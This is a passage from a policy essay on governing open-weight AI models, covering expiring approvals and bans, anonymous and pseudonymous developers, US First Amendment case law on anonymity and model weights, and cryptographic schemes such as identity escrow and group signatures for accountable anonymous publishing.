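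Approvals and bans should expire for different reasons. An approval should cover a particular version of a model and lapse when the developer replaces that version, because it becomes unreliable once the model changes. Bans should expire because they become unfair if the company changes and nobody looks again. If bans lapsed after, say, two years unless officials renewed them with current evidence, the government would have to review them, whereas an indefinite ban leaves that burden on the company.

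A company that loses its place, or lands on a blacklist, needs to know why. A developer can fix or dispute a specific failed test, but not a general statement about risk. Governments sometimes have to keep intelligence secret, and if they wait for proof that a company has diverted chips, the chips may already be gone. Letting an independent judge see the secret evidence is a reasonable compromise. For small developers, the speed of an appeal matters as much as its fairness. Unless the model poses an urgent danger, the operator could leave it on the list, with a warning, until someone has heard the appeal.

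Countries could also recognise one another's test results. A developer that had to pass the same $20,000 test in five countries would pay $100,000, and mutual recognition would reduce that to $20,000. However, developers might all go to the most lenient laboratory, so participating countries would have to agree on a common test and occasionally repeat one another's work. The United States and China are unlikely to accept each other's approvals soon, but they don't need to for open-weight models, because an American laboratory can download a Chinese model and run the test itself.

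## Anonymous developers

A laboratory can test a published model without knowing who made it, so a system based on tests could allow developers to withhold their names. Some of these developers are fully anonymous, with nothing to link one release to the next. Others are pseudonymous and keep the same username for years, so people can judge a new release by the earlier ones.

### Who publishes without a name

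Well-known companies sometimes release models anonymously for a few days at a time. On 20 August 2026 a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on the OpenRouter marketplace. OpenRouter's page *Ox Alpha* attributed it to a third party "who has chosen to remain anonymous during this preview". A week later Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, claimed the model and published its weights, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). Many developers had already guessed that the model was Z.ai's from its tokenizer, error messages and habits of wording.

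*有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), lists several earlier cases. Xiaomi and Ant Group had previewed models on OpenRouter under code names, and Alibaba had entered an unnamed video model in a blind ranking, where it overtook models from ByteDance and Kuaishou. According to the article, companies do this because foreign developers who would ignore a release from a little-known Chinese company will try a free mystery model. This is partly a publicity trick, but it also leads people to try a model they might have dismissed because of its origin.

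Users take on a risk in return. Constantin (2026) reported in *A free AI model is winning over developers* that Ox Alpha's unnamed provider kept every prompt, so programmers were handing their code to a company they couldn't identify. When Union Alpha, another model from an unnamed provider, followed in September, the coding tool OpenCode told users that the model's provider kept no data, according to AI前线's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭*. Users couldn't check that promise or hold a known company to it.

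Hobbyists are probably a much larger group. People customarily use usernames on model hubs, and someone who merges models in the evening may not want an employer to know. Volunteer groups often form online, and their members may know one another only by username and have no legal entity to name.

Researchers who fear their government or employer have the strongest case for anonymity. They might publish a model trained on banned history books, or show that a powerful company's model contains a backdoor. Documented releases of this kind are hard to find, though that would be expected if the anonymity worked. The members of HonestAGI, the group that accused Huawei of copying Qwen, had an obvious reason to withhold their names, although they published an analysis rather than a model.

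Leakers and criminals also have reasons to stay anonymous. Whoever uploaded Miqu and the person who posted Llama on 4chan were distributing weights without permission, and the uploader of the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter was spreading malicious software.

Nobody appears to have counted the models that come from accounts with no stated identity. Longpre and colleagues attributed 39% of downloads to unaffiliated individuals, but many of those people use their real names. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compares contributors to 66,909 Hugging Face models, also by affiliation. A reliable count would be difficult because an account with an ordinary-looking name may be as anonymous as one called Audnai.

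### Anonymous speech in American law

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio against a proposed school tax. Some of them were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and the state fined her $100 for leaving out her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the US Supreme Court overturned the fine by seven votes to two. It held that freedom of speech under the First Amendment includes an author's decision to stay anonymous. The Court reasoned that authors may fear retaliation or may want readers to consider an argument without prejudging the person who made it.

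The ruling concerned political leaflets, which get the strongest protection, and the Court accepted that a state might justify a narrower identification rule. Four years later it struck down a Colorado law that made people collecting petition signatures wear name badges. But it said that a signed statement, which collectors filed with the state afterwards, intruded much less on their conversations with potential signers. A rule requiring developers to file their names with an official would be more like the statement than the badge.

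The First Amendment also restrains only governments. Hugging Face could demand a passport from every uploader tomorrow without violating it.

### Whether weights are speech

McIntyre's case helps an anonymous developer only if publishing weights counts as speech. Supporters of that view usually start from *Bernstein v. United States*. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and export rules required him to get the government's permission first. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in his favour because cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled first. The opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts have often cited it. Bernstein was also publishing under his own name, so the case doesn't address anonymity.

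Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the reasoning doesn't extend to weights. Programmers read source code, but even an expert can't read a list of billions of numbers, and people share weights mainly so that computers can run them. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions, such as distributing weights to protest AI regulation. Even then, the government could restrict the distribution if it had an important reason unrelated to the message and went no further than necessary.

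Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replies that nobody can read a digital photograph in its raw form either, yet the law protects photographs. On this view, a language model is an encoded collection of speech, and its developer uses judgment in choosing what goes in, as an editor does. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. If courts accepted this view, the government would have to show that a restriction was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, the hardest test in this area of law.

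A recent ruling on gun files favours Rozenshtein's side. Defense Distributed publishes files for 3D-printing guns that have no serial number, and New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to unlicensed residents. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment doesn't cover "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". Whether it covers a particular piece of code depends on its form and purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what it communicates. The company lost because its complaint didn't supply those facts. It has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026, docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*).

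Under the Third Circuit's test, Audnai's ready-to-run hacking model would have a weak claim to protection. A dissident's model trained to discuss banned books would have a stronger claim, because its maker is trying to get ideas to readers. The research paper that accompanies a model is speech under any interpretation, so a researcher could publish it anonymously even if the law required the weights to carry a name.

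Most of the other scholars doubt that the First Amendment protects model weights. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, classify sharing weights as conduct rather than speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Yet they describe government restrictions on open release as a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication. American courts distrust such bans more than punishment after publication.

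Requiring developers to give their names raises a separate problem because it forces them to disclose information. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes a ruling on a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data. The court found the law probably constitutional because it compelled speech only in a commercial setting. That reasoning fits a company with customers but would be harder to apply to a hobbyist who gives a model away.

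### The case against anonymity

People harmed by an anonymous developer's model have nobody to sue. In the bank fraud, an investigator who traced the model to a username would have nowhere to send the legal papers. The anonymous leaflet is a poor comparison because a reader can reject a bad argument, while the bank's customers never knew a model was involved.

An anonymous developer whose account is banned from a hub can also open another under a new name within minutes, and users can't distinguish the returning offender from an honest beginner. Users must either trust newcomers and sometimes get hurt, or distrust them all and penalise the honest ones.

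Both objections are strong against a developer whom nobody can reach, but weaker against one who hides their name from the public and can still be held accountable in some other way. Cryptographers and lawyers have devised several ways to do this, though model hubs have barely tried them.

### A lasting key

The simplest option is for a developer to sign every release with the same key. Users gradually learn whether releases signed with it are any good. The key would have to be a bare one, because Sigstore's default method ties signatures to a login account.

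If one release causes harm, users can stop trusting the key used to sign it and check everything else signed with that key. They don't have to trust an institution, but they can't get compensation, and the developer can discard the key and start again with a new one.

The threat of losing a reputation deters abuse only if the reputation is worth more than the gain from abusing it. Suppose a pseudonymous developer signs quantized models with a key. The developer receives $2,000 a month in donations and expects this to continue for two years. Abandoning the key would forfeit $48,000, so the developer might sell it for $60,000 to a criminal, who could use it to sign one malicious file. A newcomer's key is worth nothing, so the threat of losing it doesn't deter abuse. A key also links all of a developer's work, so a single slip, such as signing a personal project with it, could expose the person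 behind every release.

Context Fund's *NTIA Open Weights Response* recommends "anonymous-but-accountable-by-karma" accounts tied to physical security keys or biometrics. The proposal is for users of AI services, but a hub could apply it to uploaders. A banned uploader can buy another security key cheaply but would find it much harder to replace a fingerprint. That is also a problem for honest people whose biometric data leaks.

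### Identity in escrow

In identity escrow, a third party holds the developer's name and discloses it only under agreed conditions:

1. The developer proves their identity to an escrow agent, such as a notary or a nonprofit.
2. The agent signs a statement that it has verified the person who holds a particular signing key.
3. The hub publishes the model under a pseudonym, along with that statement.
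4. If the model causes harm, a victim asks a court to order the agent to reveal the name.

American courts already handle similar requests to identify anonymous internet posters, and many require the claimant to produce some evidence before they order a website to name a poster. Once the agent reveals the developer's name, victims and prosecutors have the same options they would have had if the name had been public from the start.

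Developers have to trust the escrow agent to keep their identity secret, and victims have to trust it to have checked the documents properly. A hacker might steal its records, or a government might force it to open them, which could leave a dissident worse off than with no escrow at all.

Splitting the secret reduces this danger. The agent can encrypt the identity record and divide the decryption key among three organisations in different countries, so that any two of them can open it together. Suppose the key is the number 7. The agent picks a random slope, say 4, and gives the organisations the values of 7 + 4x for x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two of them can draw the line and see that it passes through 7 at x = 0. One organisation has only a single point, and lines through one point can cross zero anywhere. (Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of clock arithmetic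 to make sure that one share reveals nothing.)

If each of three organisations independently has a 10% chance of a breach, the chance that at least two suffer one is 2.8%. However, the agent that checked the passport has to delete its own copy and can't prove that it did.

### Group signatures

With a group signature, anyone can verify that some member of a group signed a file, but only a designated opener can find out which member. A federation of 500 volunteer developers could use one as follows:

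1. An issuer verifies each member and gives them a membership certificate tied to a secret that only the member knows.
2. To sign a model's manifest, the member's software encrypts the member's identity so that only the opener can read it.
3. The software adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Here the claim is that the signer holds a valid certificate and that the encrypted identity matches it.
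4. Users check the signature with one public key that serves the whole group.
5. After harm, the opener decrypts the identity and publishes a proof that it did so correctly. The proof prevents it from blaming an innocent member.

Every signature contains its maker's encrypted identity, so a member can't escape by changing usernames. Outsiders can't tell whether two releases came from the same member. This protects privacy better than a lasting key, but members can't build individual reputations, and one careless member can damage the whole group's.

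The weak point is the opener's key, because signatures stay public for years and a thief or government that obtained the key could identify the signer of every past release. The federation could split this key, too, among several organisations. Somebody who steals a member's secret can sign in that member's name, and the opener would then identify the wrong person. In a very small group, outsiders may be able to guess who signed without any key.

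### Credentials that prove one fact

A hub may only need to verify that an uploader is an adult who isn't under sanctions, without learning their name. An issuer, perhaps a bank, checks the uploader's documents and signs a digital credential containing their details. The uploader's software then sends the hub a zero-knowledge proof that the credential is genuine and that the uploader meets both conditions. The proof reveals nothing else. Sanctions lists change, so the credential has to expire regularly or the hub has to ask for a new proof.

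This alone wouldn't stop a banned uploader from returning with the same credential and a new username. To prevent it, the software can calculate a pseudonym

n = F(s, hub)

Here s is a secret number in the credential and F is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. The same person always gets the same name, n, at one hub and an unrelated n at every other hub. If the hub bans n, the person can't come back, although the hub never learns who they are. Getting a new name is then as hard as getting a new identity document.

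Victims still have nobody to sue, unless the hub combines the credential with escrow. The hub also has to trust the issuer to give each person only one secret. A banned uploader can return if the issuer gives them a new secret to replace a supposedly lost credential, or if they rent a stranger's passport.

### Deposits and sponsors

A developer could instead deposit money with the hub or an independent fund, and lose it if an arbitrator finds that they broke the rules. Victims would get some compensation without learning the developer's name. But the arbitrator has to be fair, the fund has to stay solvent, and the payment may reveal the developer's identity to a bank.

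The right deposit is hard to set. If the chance of losing a $5,000 deposit is 10%, the expected cost is $500, which wouldn't deter a criminal who hopes to make $50,000. The same $5,000 would keep out most students, so a deposit screens for wealth more than for honesty.

The last option is for a sponsor, such as a foundation or hub, to publish the model in its own name and take on the legal duties, much as a newspaper answers for an unsigned column. Victims can sue the sponsor, regulators can contact it, and it can warn users or publish a repaired version. Developers have to trust the sponsor with whatever it knows about them. If it runs out of money, victims are no better off than they would be without one. A sponsor that is liable for every model it publishes will be selective, so unknown developers could face another approved list.

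### The fine-tuner in the bank fraud

The table assumes that the fine-tuner used one of these arrangements and, generously, that the investigator has already traced the fraudster's quantized file back to the fine-tuned release.

| Arrangement | What is possible after the fraud |
|---|---|
| Lasting key | Users can avoid the fine-tuner's other models |
| Identity escrow | A court can order the agent to reveal the fine-tuner's name |
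| Group signature | The opener can reveal the name, even if the fine-tuner has changed usernames |
| Selective credential | The hub can ban the fine-tuner permanently, but the customers get no name |
| $5,000 deposit | If 1,000 customers share it, each gets $5 |
| Sponsor | The customers can sue an organisation with a known address |

Escrow and group signatures would help the customers most, provided the fine-tuner had done something legally wrong and could pay. The fraudster wouldn't use either voluntarily. A hub could require the uploader to use one, but the uploader might then share the file elsewhere.

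### Where anonymity could end

A computing threshold is the easiest way to decide which developers must identify themselves. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes thousands of chips, along with staff and investors, so some people always know who the developer is. Requiring the developer to give its name would be a small burden. Previews like Ox Alpha could continue if the hub kept the company's name on file and disclosed how the company handled users' data.

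But such a rule would miss the anonymous developers who worry people most, those like Audnai who strip the safeguards from someone else's powerful model. A capability threshold would cover them by requiring anyone who publishes a model able to carry out serious cyberattacks, including a derivative, to leave a verified name in escrow. People who publish weaker models could remain anonymous.

This would burden harmless developers too. Someone who only quantized GLM-5.3 to make it cheaper to run would have to register to publish the result, because it would have nearly the same abilities as the original. Hubs could reduce this burden by accepting one escrowed identity for all of a developer's releases.

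A researcher in danger might not trust any escrow agent. They could still publish a paper anonymously, or demonstrate the same flaw on a small model below the threshold. That would usually be enough, but not if the flaw existed only in the powerful model.

American courts might also object. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme regardless. For films and other speech that needs a permit, those protections include a quick decision and prompt access to a judge. An escrow rule with clear criteria and a short deadline would be easier to defend than one that let officials decide case by case who may stay anonymous.
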